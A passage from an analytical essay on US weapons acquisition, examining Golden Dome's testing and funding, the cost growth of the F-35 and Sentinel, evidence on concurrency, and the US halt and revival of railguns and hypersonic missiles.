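It also matters who judges the tests. Liang reports that in August 2025 the Pentagon removed nearly 100 programmes, including a constellation of missile-warning satellites, from the oversight of its independent test office. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the office did not oversee a major Golden Dome test in New Mexico in June 2026, and that a separate body leads the checking in coordination with the office. *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the programme's first large tests examined software and the links between sensors and weapons. Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy,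 says the command system "passed with flying colors", but the office has published few details. Publishing each gate's pass mark in advance would make it harder to shift the standard, as the Navy did for its aircraft jammer, though programme officials would object that secrecy protects the design from foreign intelligence.

Money is the more immediate problem. Almost all of Golden Dome's funding has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. Reconciliation supplied about $24 billion in 2025. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion, with only $398 million of it in the regular budget. In August Guetlein warned that without action by Congress "there is no Golden Dome" (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In September the Senate's majority leader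 indicated that a second reconciliation payment was unlikely.

DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the government was running on a stopgap budget on 19 November, but Holmes said she was not concerned because the office had already committed all of its 2026 money to contracts. Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion on top of the regular request, which would leave the programme with a little over half of what it had asked for. They also wanted an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

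That estimate would add information about price, since the four gates test only performance. A company can pass them with one interceptor without showing what the thousandth would cost. The companies are also spending their own money in the hope of production contracts, so they will have good reason to quote low prices when the Pentagon asks whether the weapon is affordable. Fixed-price offers for a first batch, with the companies bearing any overrun, would be better evidence than another forecast.

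## The F-35 fighter and the Sentinel missile: cost growth after commitment

The F-35 fighter and the Sentinel missile both grew so expensive that American law required the Pentagon to justify or end them, and both programs continued. The Pentagon started buying the F-35, a stealth aircraft, years before it finished testing the design. With Sentinel, a new intercontinental missile, the Air Force committed to a price before it knew whether it could reuse the old missile silos.

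### Building the F-35 while testing it

In October 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop three versions of the F-35: the A for ordinary runways, the B for short take-offs and vertical landings, and the C for aircraft carriers. It hoped to have them in service between 2010 and 2012. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) gives the official estimates since then, in billions of dollars and without removing inflation:

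| Date of estimate | Development | Procurement | Total, with construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 34.4 | 196.6 | 233.0 |
| March 2012 | 55.2 | 335.7 | 395.7 |
| December 2022 | 79.8 | 358.5 | 442.3 |
| December 2023 | 87.4 | 393.8 | 485.2 |

The totals understate the early increase because the Pentagon also cut the planned fleet from 2,866 aircraft to 2,457 between 2001 and 2012. Over that period, the cost per aircraft, including its share of development, rose from about $81 million to $161 million.

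Production of the F-35 began in 2006. The first F-35 flew that December, but it was a prototype built before engineers had redesigned the airframe to save weight. Test aircraft with the new structure flew in 2008 (F-35B), 2009 (F-35A) and 2010 (F-35C). Meanwhile, the Pentagon ordered more aircraft every year.

Each F-35 takes a couple of years to build. While the factory builds them, pilots fly test aircraft, and ground rigs bend spare airframes to imitate decades of use. In November 2010, a main bulkhead in an F-35B airframe cracked after about 1,500 hours of simulated flying, in a test that was supposed to run for 16,000. When a test exposes a weak part, engineers have to design a stronger one and test that too. The factory then fits the new part to aircraft that are still early enough on the line to take it. Mechanics later have to open up the aircraft that were further along, and all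 those already delivered, to replace or reinforce the weak part.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reported that the F-35 programme had completed about 34 per cent of its planned flight testing by November 2012. The programme was then starting the fifth of 11 initial production batches.

On 6 February 2012, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice" (Breaking Defense, 2012). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he blamed optimistic predictions that design software and simulation would keep serious problems from turning up in tests. If those predictions had been right, concurrency would have cost very little.

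GAO names concurrency and a lack of adequate knowledge as the major drivers of the F-35's cost growth, but repairs to finished aircraft account for very little of it. In 2013 GAO reported that the programme expected to spend about $1.7 billion on this rework over ten years of production. That was roughly 3 per cent of the $57.8 billion the Pentagon then planned to spend on 289 aircraft before flight testing ended, and about 1 per cent of the $163 billion by which the programme's cost estimate had grown since 2001.

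The decision rule for the submarine sensor treated a device that failed its trials as worthless, but a fighter with a weak bulkhead is still worth repairing. When tests mostly find repairable faults, testing first saves only the cost of the repairs, which may be small.

The repair bill does not include every cost. By 2008 the programme had identified problems with the aircraft's power and cooling. The engine now has to work harder than its designers intended, and officials estimate that the extra wear has added $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost. With a longer testing phase, the programme might have developed a better cooling system before the factory had built hundreds of aircraft, although part of the demand for cooling comes from later upgrades. The Pentagon also has no plan to give the next set of upgrades to aircraft with the older computers, so the early buyers will keep a less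 capable fighter.

### The breach of 2010

In March 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that the F-35's unit cost had risen more than 50 per cent above its original baseline, after inflation. This was a critical breach of the Nunn-McCurdy law, named after the senator and the congressman who sponsored it in the early 1980s. The law compared a programme's unit cost with two baselines:

| Breach | Above the current baseline | Above the original baseline | Consequence |
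|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the Pentagon certifies it |

Congress added the original baseline in 2006, because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by resetting the baseline whenever costs rose.

To certify a programme, the Secretary of Defense had to find that:

- it was essential to national security;
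- no alternative would do the job acceptably for less;
- the new cost estimates were reasonable;
- it mattered more than the programmes that would lose money to pay for it;
- its managers could control further costs.

The Pentagon also had to withdraw the programme's most recent approval and restructure it.

The Pentagon certified the F-35 in June 2010. It then added time and money for testing, and in early 2012 it postponed the purchase of 179 aircraft until after 2017. This was a partial pause, since production continued at a lower rate than planned.

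Delaying the F-35 also risked raising its price. International Business Times' *Lockheed's F-35 fighter jet under renewed pressure* reported that the delay could lead the eight partner countries to cut or postpone their own orders. Australia was already rethinking its purchase of 12 aircraft, and Turkey had put off buying two. Smaller orders raise the price of each remaining aircraft, which can drive away more buyers. The Pentagon also tried to make Lockheed pay for more of the mistakes, and Kendall told a Senate committee that he was negotiating contracts for the sixth and seventh lots under which the company would bear the risk of any overrun.

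### New upgrades, same method

The current round of upgrades, called Block 4, includes new weapons and better radar. As of September 2025, it was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late. Many of its features need a $1.9 billion set of computer hardware and software called Technology Refresh 3. Lockheed began building aircraft with the new hardware before the software worked.

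The Pentagon responded by refusing to accept new F-35s for a year. It ended that halt in July 2024 and began taking aircraft with a cut-down version of the software (Defense One, 2025). *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024) reports that the Pentagon also withheld $5 million per aircraft until the new jets could fly in combat. That is about 6 per cent of the price of an F-35A, a fairly mild penalty given that the jets were not ready for combat. In 2024 Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft, all of them late, by an average of 238 days.

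GAO found that the contract had allowed Lockheed to deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its on-time bonus. In September 2025, officials expected combat-ready aircraft with the new computers in 2026, three years behind plan. They expected a reduced Block 4 upgrade in 2031.

The Marine Corps has since accepted aircraft with a larger gap in their equipment. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported in June 2026 that a new radar was running late and that Lockheed had delivered six F-35Bs without one. *Six brand new F-35Bs entered service without radar* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the jets carry ballast in its place and that the radar is not due until 2028.

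### The F-35 and China's stealth fighters

The best defence of early production is the size of the fleet. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in 2015, the Air Force in 2016 and the Navy in 2019. By September 2025 Lockheed had delivered more than 1,100 aircraft to the United States and its allies, nearly 1,000 of them before the Pentagon completed the original development programme in March 2024. If the Pentagon had waited until then to buy any, the United States and its allies would have hardly any F-35s today.

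China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. A carrier version of the smaller J-35 flew in 2021, and China's newest carrier launched one by catapult in 2025. The F-35 entered service in 2015, two years before the J-20 and about a decade before the J-35. But the United States had already had a stealth fighter, the F-22, in service since 2005.

Fear of China does not seem to have caused the rush. In 2009 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, said China was projected to have no fighters of this class by 2020. His forecast was wrong by at least three years, so China was closer to having them than those rushing the F-35 believed. Time's *The Pentagon's Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline* argued that no threat had justified such early production, and that the Pentagon should have improved its older fighters until the F-35 was ready.

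The United States could probably have bought fewer F-35s early on and still met the same dates. The Marines declared the F-35B ready with a squadron of ten aircraft, when Lockheed had already delivered more than a hundred F-35s of all types. Testing and software determined when the first squadron could fight, and extra aircraft did not speed up either. The extra aircraft did help to train pilots and build up the factory, and cutting early orders would have left the United States with a smaller fleet in the 2020s.

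The number of aircraft delivered also overstates the number available to fly. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) counts more than 800 American F-35s. In fiscal year 2025 they were able to fly at least one of their missions 44 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent in 2021, and all of their missions 25 per cent of the time. At those rates, about 350 aircraft in a fleet of 800 can fly at least one of their missions on a typical day, and 200 can fly all of them. GAO points to a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, so it is not clear that early production caused the low rates.

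### Sentinel's silos

The Air Force began full development of Sentinel in September 2020, to replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III. It expected to pay about $78 billion for 659 missiles and everything needed to launch them, or roughly $118 million per missile. In January 2024 it told Congress that the unit cost had risen by at least 37 per cent, past the 25 per cent threshold for a critical breach. By July the estimate had reached about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the original estimate. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) treats that figure as a minimum and the true cost as uncertain.

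Officials blame Sentinel's cost growth on the construction work instead of the missile (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The Air Force had hoped to reuse many of Minuteman III's more than 600 facilities, which are spread across five states. Its analysts then found that much of the old infrastructure was too decayed or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos, at first mostly on land it already owned. By October 2026 it was considering buying land for up to 120 of them and had begun a new environmental study to supplement one finished in 2023.

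Sentinel's cost grew because the Air Force committed to an estimate that rested on an untested assumption about the concrete in its existing silos. Early production played no part, since the Air Force had not started producing the missile. It could have tested the assumption without a new missile. It had maintained the silos for half a century, and before 2020 it could have surveyed a sample and rebuilt one or two for a tiny fraction of $78 billion. It is now running trials of this kind. GAO reports that the programme is building a full-scale prototype silo and has used a pilot project to check its methods for laying fibre-optic cable.

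The missile also has problems, though officials consider it the most mature part of the programme. Several components showed faults in ground tests, and those faults may force design changes. As of January 2026 only four of 15 critical technologies were mature, and programmers had written about 18 per cent of the software.

### What the forced review changed

The Pentagon certified Sentinel to continue in July 2024 but withdrew the approval it had given in 2020. In February 2025 the Air Force told the contractor, Northrop Grumman, to suspend design and construction of the launch facilities while work on the missile continued. The review thus led to a pause in the part of the programme that most needed one. GAO sees the restructuring as a chance to settle the silo design, fix the programme's design tools and reconsider its performance requirements.

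The review could affect how the Air Force builds Sentinel, but it was never likely to end the programme. Once officials consider a weapon essential and see no cheaper alternative, a programme can pass the first two tests for certification at almost any price, and the contractor knows it. The law is more likely to end a programme when the country can do without the weapon. In October 2008, for example, the Pentagon declined to certify the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter after a critical breach and cancelled it, and the Army went on flying older helicopters.

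The Air Force also changed what "first flight" means for the Sentinel. In February 2026, GAO reported that first flight was due in March 2028, about four years late. By July, the Air Force had adopted a new test plan with five launches from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027. The first launch from a silo, which the programme had previously called first flight, is now due between April and June 2030. Workers have already stacked an inert missile for the 2027 tests (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*).

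Flying early from a simple pad makes sense because engineers will learn sooner how the missile behaves. But by the old definition of first flight, the date has slipped another two years.

The Air Force aims to get new approval for Sentinel's full development in December 2026. Its target for putting the first missiles in service is the early 2030s (Losey 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). As of September, new cost figures were not ready (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). The price should be the most important number in the December decision, since the original price caused the breach.

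Sentinel's delay means keeping Minuteman III longer, possibly until 2050, 14 years beyond the plan. In January 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of US Strategic Command, insisted that it was impossible to extend the missile's life again. If Minuteman III lasts until 2050, he overstated the danger of waiting, though he may still have been right that waiting is risky. The Air Force test-launches several of the missiles each year, and GAO warns that the Air Force will have to manage its supply of parts carefully to continue these tests for another two decades.

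China has built about 320 new missile silos since 2020, which adds to the political pressure. But the United States has had land-based nuclear missiles since 1959, so no rival can get them first. The risk of delaying Sentinel is that Minuteman III might become unreliable before its replacement is ready. Engineers can measure that risk by testing the old missile, which is much easier than judging a rival's intentions.

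### Does concurrency usually raise costs?

The F-35 and Sentinel are famous partly because they went badly. In a 1988 study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass looked for a general pattern in 14 weapons that entered full development in the 1970s and later reached the forces. He measured concurrency as the share of the time scheduled for a weapon's first realistic field trials that fell after the approval of production. For cost growth, he divided the latest unit cost by the original estimate, after removing the effects of inflation and changes in the number ordered. He measured delay as a percentage of the time originally planned between the start of full development and entry into service.

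| Concurrency | Weapons | Average unit cost, as % of original estimate | Average delay, as % of planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 288 | 49 |
| Medium | 5 | 233 | 71 |
| Low | 5 | 193 | 59 |

Costs tended to rise more in the more concurrent programmes, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.38, so concurrency accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth. With only 14 weapons, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly one time in five.

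The group averages are also sensitive to individual programs. The Copperhead artillery shell cost more than five times its original estimate. Without it, the high group's average falls to 208 per cent, below the medium group's. The CH-47 helicopter had the same level of concurrency as Copperhead but cost only 41 per cent more than planned.

Glass reported a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delay, which is close to zero. Based on the figures in his table, the correlation is negative, meaning that more concurrent programmes tended to be delayed very slightly less.

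Glass acknowledged that the data were thin. He used testing time because the services lacked complete records of the number of tests, and he could not separate the cost of fixing faults from the cost of later improvements. His sample also leaves out every weapon that never entered service, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. This omission probably makes concurrency look safer than it is.

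Other studies have not found a stronger link. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed 62 programmes going back to 1940 and found no correlation between concurrency and success in meeting cost, schedule or performance goals. *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009) measured concurrency as the share of development money that Congress authorised in the same years as production money, and also found no general relationship with cost growth. In one test, programmes with little planned concurrency did worse than programmes with a lot.

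A change of policy provides better evidence for testing first. In 1969 David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, introduced "fly before you buy" and required more work to reduce technical risk before full development began. McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found that average growth in unit cost fell from about 74 per cent before the reforms to 37 per cent in a later group of programmes, mostly because fewer programmes had extreme cost growth. Packard also banned a type of contract that fixed the price of development and production together. McNicol attributes a substantial part of the improvement to that ban, so testing explains only some of it.

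McNicol also broke down the 37 per cent by cause. The figure comes from 45 programmes that began full development between fiscal years 1987 and 2002. About 12 percentage points came from decisions to buy a better weapon than first planned, roughly 21 from unrealistic assumptions in the original baseline, and at most about 4 from poor management and outside events.

These findings can be reconciled because Packard's reforms addressed what officials knew before they set the baseline, while the studies of concurrency measured the overlap between later stages. Sentinel's problem was almost entirely a bad baseline. The F-35 had both a bad baseline and heavy concurrency, but its small repair bill suggests that the baseline contributed more to its cost growth. Twelve of McNicol's 45 programmes ended more than 50 per cent over their baselines, so the F-35 and Sentinel are worse than average but not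 extreme outliers.

### The Pentagon's programmes in 2026

GAO's annual assessment of July 2026 covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The major programmes are now expected to take just over 12 years on average from start to first usable capability. GAO expects that average to rise because it excludes six programmes so delayed that their new dates are still being worked out. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 reported cost increases, totalling $122 billion.

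Waits of 12 years make concurrency, or starting production before development is finished, tempting. The Pentagon's five-year fast track is meant to be the alternative, but immature technology has slowed it down. Eight programmes still on the fast track joined it with immature technology, and seven of them have not finished maturing it. The project to give the B-52 bomber new engines left the fast track for the ordinary process and is now expected to take 14 years in all.

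The Army's augmented-reality headset, which displays information in front of a soldier's eyes, shows how much more concurrency can cost when a product cannot be fixed later. The Army produced almost 10,000 headsets in two versions. Soldiers disliked the first in field trials, and the Army skipped such trials for the second. An Army evaluation found the headsets hard to wear and no better than existing equipment. The contractor's design prevents the Army from updating the headsets or reusing their parts, so all of them will stay in storage.

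The KC-46 tanker, a converted Boeing airliner, is a more defensible case. By January 2026 the Air Force had ordered 173 and received 101, although Boeing was still redesigning the refuelling boom and the cameras that guide it. Aircraft bought before the redesign is finished will need the new equipment later. The programme office argues that accepting tankers while fixing them is the fastest and most cost-effective way to get a fully working fleet. This is plausible for an aircraft that can already do much of its job, especially when the tankers it replaces are so old.

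A slow programme can also fail. The new ground control system for GPS satellites spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found that unsolved problems were piling up because the programme failed to use feedback from operators. More time would have helped only if the programme had used it to give those operators working software.

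### Which programmes get rushed

All these comparisons share a weakness because concurrency is not assigned at random. Services tend to rush the weapons they want most urgently, which are often the most technically difficult. Such weapons would probably overrun even if developed more slowly, so in a simple comparison the effects of their difficulty look like effects of concurrency.

The bias can also run the other way. Birchler and colleagues interviewed Pentagon and Navy officials about why programmes overlap development with production. Urgency was one reason, but planners also allow concurrency when they judge the risk to be small. If those judgements are even partly right, the rushed programmes include many easy ones, which makes concurrency look harmless. Urgent programmes may also attract better managers and steadier funding.

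Suppose concurrency always adds 30 percentage points to a programme's cost growth. Without it, an easy programme's cost would grow by 20 per cent and a hard one's by 100 per cent. The services have ten of each and rush ten of the 20.

| Programmes rushed | Average growth if rushed | Average growth if not rushed | Apparent effect of concurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hard, 2 easy | 114% | 36% | +78 points |
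| 2 hard, 8 easy | 66% | 84% | −18 points |

The true effect is 30 points in both rows. A study of the first group would estimate more than twice that, and a study of the second would make concurrency appear to save money. A mix of the two habits could produce a correlation near zero, like those in the studies from 1977 to 2009, even if concurrency did serious harm.

The same problem affects GAO's evidence on mature technology. Its example of a fast-track success, the F-15EX fighter, started with proven technology and reached full production within five years, but it is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. Its success supports buying familiar designs quickly, but is much weaker evidence about how to develop a new one.

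To get better evidence, Glass suggested that the Pentagon also draw up a plan with as little concurrency as possible for each urgent, highly concurrent programme, and update it as engineers learned more about the weapon. Congress could then compare the two plans before committing money, and analysts could later estimate what the rush had gained or lost. He thought the second plan would take enough work that it should be reserved for the most important programmes. Someone outside the programme office would also need to write it, because the office's staff would have a strong incentive to make the slower plan look bad.

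## Railguns and hypersonic missiles: stopping while rivals continue

The studies of concurrency mostly compare programmes that kept going, so they cannot show what a country loses by stopping. Railguns and hypersonic missiles are better evidence, because the United States stopped or slowed work on both while other countries carried on. In July 2021 the US Navy announced it was halting work on its railgun, a gun that uses electricity to fire projectiles. In March 2023 the US Air Force said it would not buy its first hypersonic missile. The United States has since put both weapons back into its plans.

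A country can be the first to test a weapon, the first to equip a unit with it, or the first to gain an advantage from it in war. With railguns and hypersonic missiles, the country that tested first was often not the first to field them, and fielding them has so far brought little visible advantage in war.

### How a railgun works

A railgun holds its projectile between two parallel metal rails. A very large electric current runs up one rail, crosses to the other through a conducting piece behind the projectile, and runs back down. The current creates a magnetic field that pushes the conducting piece and the projectile forward. Doubling the current quadruples the force. The gun needs no propellant, and its rounds are smaller and cheaper than missiles.

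In an American test in 2008, a 3.2-kilogram slug left the gun at 2,520 metres per second, more than seven times the speed of sound, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. At that speed, the slug had about as much energy as a ten-tonne lorry travelling at 160 kilometres an hour. The Navy wanted roughly three times that energy, 32 megajoules, and ten shots a minute. Such a gun would put more than 5 megawatts into its projectiles, and the ship would have to generate considerably more because much of the electricity turns into heat. Railguns therefore need bulky energy stores and cooling systems, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years*.

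Each shot also damages the rails, and a worn barrel loses range and accuracy and can become dangerous. At ten shots a minute, a barrel that lasts 200 rounds would wear out in 20 minutes. Longer range makes these problems worse because, ignoring air resistance, doubling the range takes twice the energy per shot.

The Navy hoped its railgun would hit targets up to 100 nautical miles away, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. That is several times the range of an ordinary naval gun, but many anti-ship missiles fly much farther, so a ship would have to sail well within their reach to use its railgun.

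### The halt of 2021

The Navy spent about $500 million on the railgun from 2005 to 2021. Its annual funding requests fell from about $28 million for fiscal year 2019 to $9.5 million for 2021. TWZ's *The Navy's Railgun Looks Like It's Finally Facing The Axe* reports that Congress added $20 million that year that the Navy had not requested. The Navy repeatedly postponed a trial at sea and never held one.

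The Navy said it had "decided to pause" railgun work because of tight budgets, the difficulty of fitting the gun into a ship's combat system, and the promise of other weapons. NavWeaps attributes the halt to short barrel life and a low rate of fire. The pause was a cancellation, since the Navy scheduled no further tests and set no date for resuming. However, it stored the gun and kept the data, so it could restart the work later.

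Japan continued developing railguns, and in October 2023 its defence technology agency announced what it called the world's first railgun firing from a ship. In the summer of 2025 the same test ship, the *Asuka*, fired at a towed target vessel, as Naval News reported in *Japan Successfully Fires Ship-Mounted Railgun at Target Vessel for First Time*. Photographs showed several hits. Asia Times gives the projectile's speed as about 2,300 metres per second and the barrel's life as more than 200 rounds.

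Japan thus took the lead in testing at sea, but with a much smaller gun. Its projectiles weigh about a third of a kilogram, so each carries less than a tenth of the energy of the American slug fired in 2008. The towed target could not manoeuvre or shoot back. Japan has not put the gun into service, and the barrel would still wear out quickly in a long fight.

Japan may also have a follower advantage. Its officials met US Navy representatives in 2024 to discuss using the earlier American work. If Japan solves the barrel problem, the United States might in turn learn from its ally.

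There is less evidence about China. Photographs from 2018 show a naval ship carrying a large turret that appears to hold a railgun. They show that China was interested in the weapon, but not how far the gun could shoot or how long its barrel lasted, and the programme's present state is unclear. On the public evidence, no navy has a railgun in service, so halting its programme has not yet put the United States behind in fielded railguns.

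### A railgun for the battleship

On 22 December 2025 the Trump administration announced a new class of battleship, the first the Navy would buy since the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Guided Missile Battleship (BBG[X]) Program* (2026). The nuclear-powered ship would displace about 35,000 tons and carry missiles, lasers and a railgun.

The Navy had fired its old railgun over three days in February 2025 in New Mexico, after disclosing no firings for more than three years. The test was for a Pentagon office that develops hypersonic technology, so the Navy may have been using the gun only to launch test objects at high speed. The Navy has not said whether the battleship would carry a version of this gun or a new design.

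The ship would cost far more than the railgun programme did. In *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026), CBO estimated $275 billion for 15 ships, including about $23 billion for the first. The $500 million already spent on the railgun is about 2 per cent of the first ship's estimated price. The Navy also plans to start ordering the other 14 ships in fiscal year 2029, years before it expects the first to enter service in 2036.

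The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would bar the Navy from signing a contract to build the first Trump-class battleship until its secretary certified that the planned weapons were mature enough. Trevithick (2026) points out in *Congress' Proposed Trump Class Battleship Program Guardrails Met With White House Pushback* that the bill does not name the weapons or define "mature enough". The secretary could therefore set an easy standard, much as the Navy did for its aircraft jammer. He could also drop the railgun from the first ship and certify the rest. The White House opposed the requirement because it might delay the programme.

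The railgun's revival depended on the battleship, whose budget was unsettled. The House bill would still authorise the $1 billion the Navy wanted for early purchases. The Senate's version would authorise none of it, and an aide called the request "early to need", according to Roll Call. House appropriators were willing to provide the money but warned that the Navy had not finished the design or settled its requirements. In November 2026 Senate appropriators removed the $1 billion from their own bill (*Senate Appropriators Cut $20B from Navy Shipbuilding Request*, 2026). Opposition in both parties had been growing even before the Democrats' gains in that month's elections, according to *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026).

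### What hypersonic missiles add

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, can manoeuvre, and spends most of its flight inside the atmosphere. Sayler (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, describes the two main types. A rocket launches a *glide vehicle*, which glides to its target without an engine. A *hypersonic cruise missile* has an engine that burns fuel using oxygen from the air.

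Hypersonic missiles are no faster than long-range ballistic missiles, but they fly below midcourse defences such as the American interceptors in Alaska, which work above the atmosphere. They can also change course on the way, which makes their targets harder to predict. But some ballistic missiles carry warheads that manoeuvre as they descend, and these can also evade defences near the target.

Hypersonic flight through air keeps a missile's surface as hot as 3,000°F, and its electronics have to survive that heat. Engineers need many flight tests to learn how materials and airflow behave at such temperatures. In its January 2023 report *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, CBO called the heat the main remaining technical problem.

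CBO also estimated that buying 300 land- or sea-launched hypersonic missiles and keeping them in service for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion in 2023 dollars, or about $60 million each. The same number of ballistic missiles with similar range and manoeuvring warheads would cost $13.4 billion, or about $45 million each. Neither estimate includes cost overruns, which seem more likely with the newer technology.

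CBO judged that hypersonic missiles would be no more likely to reach their targets unless the enemy had very effective midcourse defences, which no potential American adversary had deployed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons* quotes CBO's conclusion that the missiles would offer "a niche capability" against targets that are both well defended and extremely urgent. A stealthy cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, which could be used against less urgent targets, costs about $1.4 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

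These findings weaken the argument that the United States needs hypersonic missiles because its rivals have them. China and Russia face American midcourse defences, so a missile that flies under them is worth more to those countries than to the United States. V in the decision rule can therefore differ greatly between two rivals building similar weapons.

### The Air Force's first hypersonic missile

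The AGM-183A Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW) is a glide vehicle on a rocket that a B-52 bomber carries under its wing. In 2021, before the rocket had flown, the Air Force asked Congress for $161 million to buy the first 12 missiles.

| Date | What the Air Force tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Rocket | The missile did not leave the bomber |
| July 2021 | Rocket | The missile left the bomber, but its motor did not ignite |
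| December 2021 | Rocket | The crew could not complete the launch |
| May and July 2022 | Rocket | Two successes |
| December 2022 | Complete missile | Success |
| March 2023 | Complete missile | Failure |
| August and October 2023 | Complete missile | The Air Force did not say whether the tests succeeded |
| March 2024 | Complete missile, launched near Guam | The Air Force did not say whether the test succeeded |

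Two weeks after the March 2023 failure, the Air Force told Congress that it would finish the tests but did not intend to buy the missile. Frank Kendall, who had called the F-35's early production "acquisition malpractice", was by then Secretary of the Air Force. He preferred the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM), which is smaller and fits on fighters.

The Air Force requested no money for ARRW for fiscal year 2025. But in June 2025 it asked for about $387 million to buy the missile, Montalbano (2025) reported in *Air Force breathes life into hypersonic programs in FY-26*. It received $362 million and then sought $452 million for 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force May Miss Historic Budget Boom With Cautious Proposals, Expert Fears*. It also requested $296 million to develop an improved version, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The improved missile would have a seeker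 and a data link, which it needs to hit moving ships, according to TWZ's *New Version Of Bomber-Launched ARRW Hypersonic Missile Is A Ship Killer*.

The delay was close to what a policy of testing before buying would have required. The Air Force completed three more flights after its decision in 2023, and production money followed about two years after the last flight. If it had bought 12 missiles when it first proposed to, it would have committed, before the weapon had flown successfully, to a version that could not hit moving ships.

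The return to production is harder to judge. Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $387 Million for ARRW Production* notes that the Air Force has not published how many missiles it is buying or at what price. The Air Force has also not said how the last three flights went. Officials with access to secret data may have good reasons for buying ARRW, but outsiders cannot check whether it meets a stated standard at a stated price.

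### The missiles that rivals fielded first

The Army and Navy share a missile that carries a glide vehicle. The Army calls the missile Dark Eagle. In early 2023 the Navy planned to deploy it on a destroyer, the *Zumwalt*, in 2025, but as of mid-2026 the first test launch from that ship was scheduled for 2027. The Army had to abandon several launches in 2023, which it blamed on the launcher, and was still working to field its version in mid-2026.

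GAO's June 2025 assessment put the cost of the first Dark Eagle battery at about $2.7 billion, up $150 million from a year earlier. It also found that delays in designing the Air Force's cruise missile had cut planned flight tests from seven to five. The Air Force nevertheless wants to repeat the practice of concurrency and start buying that missile in 2027 while still developing it, with $404 million for production and $806 million for development.

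The United States had an early lead in testing. In November 2011 the Army flew a glide vehicle across the Pacific, more than two years before China's first known test. But in the next American test, in 2014, a safety officer destroyed the rocket seconds after launch, and the design did not fly successfully again until 2017. China tested its own glide vehicle repeatedly in those years. In 2019 it displayed the DF-17, the missile that carries the vehicle, and by the Pentagon's account it began fielding the missile in 2020. Infrequent American testing had much the same effect as a pause, though no American official had declared one.

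Russia put Avangard, a nuclear-armed glide vehicle, into service in December 2019. Two years earlier it had begun deploying Kinzhal, which it calls a hypersonic missile. Kinzhal is essentially a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and it probably doesn't meet CBO's definition of a hypersonic missile.

Russia first fired the Kinzhal at Ukraine in March 2022, and in May 2023 Ukrainian forces shot one down with an American-made Patriot system. Kinzhals have also hit targets, but they have not given Russia a decisive advantage. The Kinzhal's record in Ukraine is weak evidence about the DF-17, which flies differently and which no country has used in war.

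### Falling behind or avoiding a bad purchase

The United States fell behind China and Russia in fielding hypersonic missiles. The strongest reason to worry is that in a war over Taiwan, American forces might have only minutes to destroy a mobile missile launcher deep inside Chinese defences. A cruise missile would take more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. The Congressional Budget Office accepted that striking such a target within 15 to 30 minutes could be valuable.

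CBO's cheaper alternative, ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads, was also largely hypothetical. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American ground-launched missiles of intermediate range until the United States withdrew in 2019, so the country had neither these nor hypersonic missiles in the 2010s. Any savings from waiting should be weighed against the years the country went without a fast long-range conventional missile.

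However, American forces ran short of more ordinary weapons in 2026. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee concluded that the year's military operations had exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". Its bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, provides $40.6 billion for long-term contracts for nine munitions, including Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. None of the nine is a hypersonic glide or cruise missile. The fighting that year included a war with Iran, whose defences are much weaker than China's, so it is weak evidence of what a war in the Pacific would require. But spending money on a few hypersonic missiles in 2022 would not have prevented this shortage.

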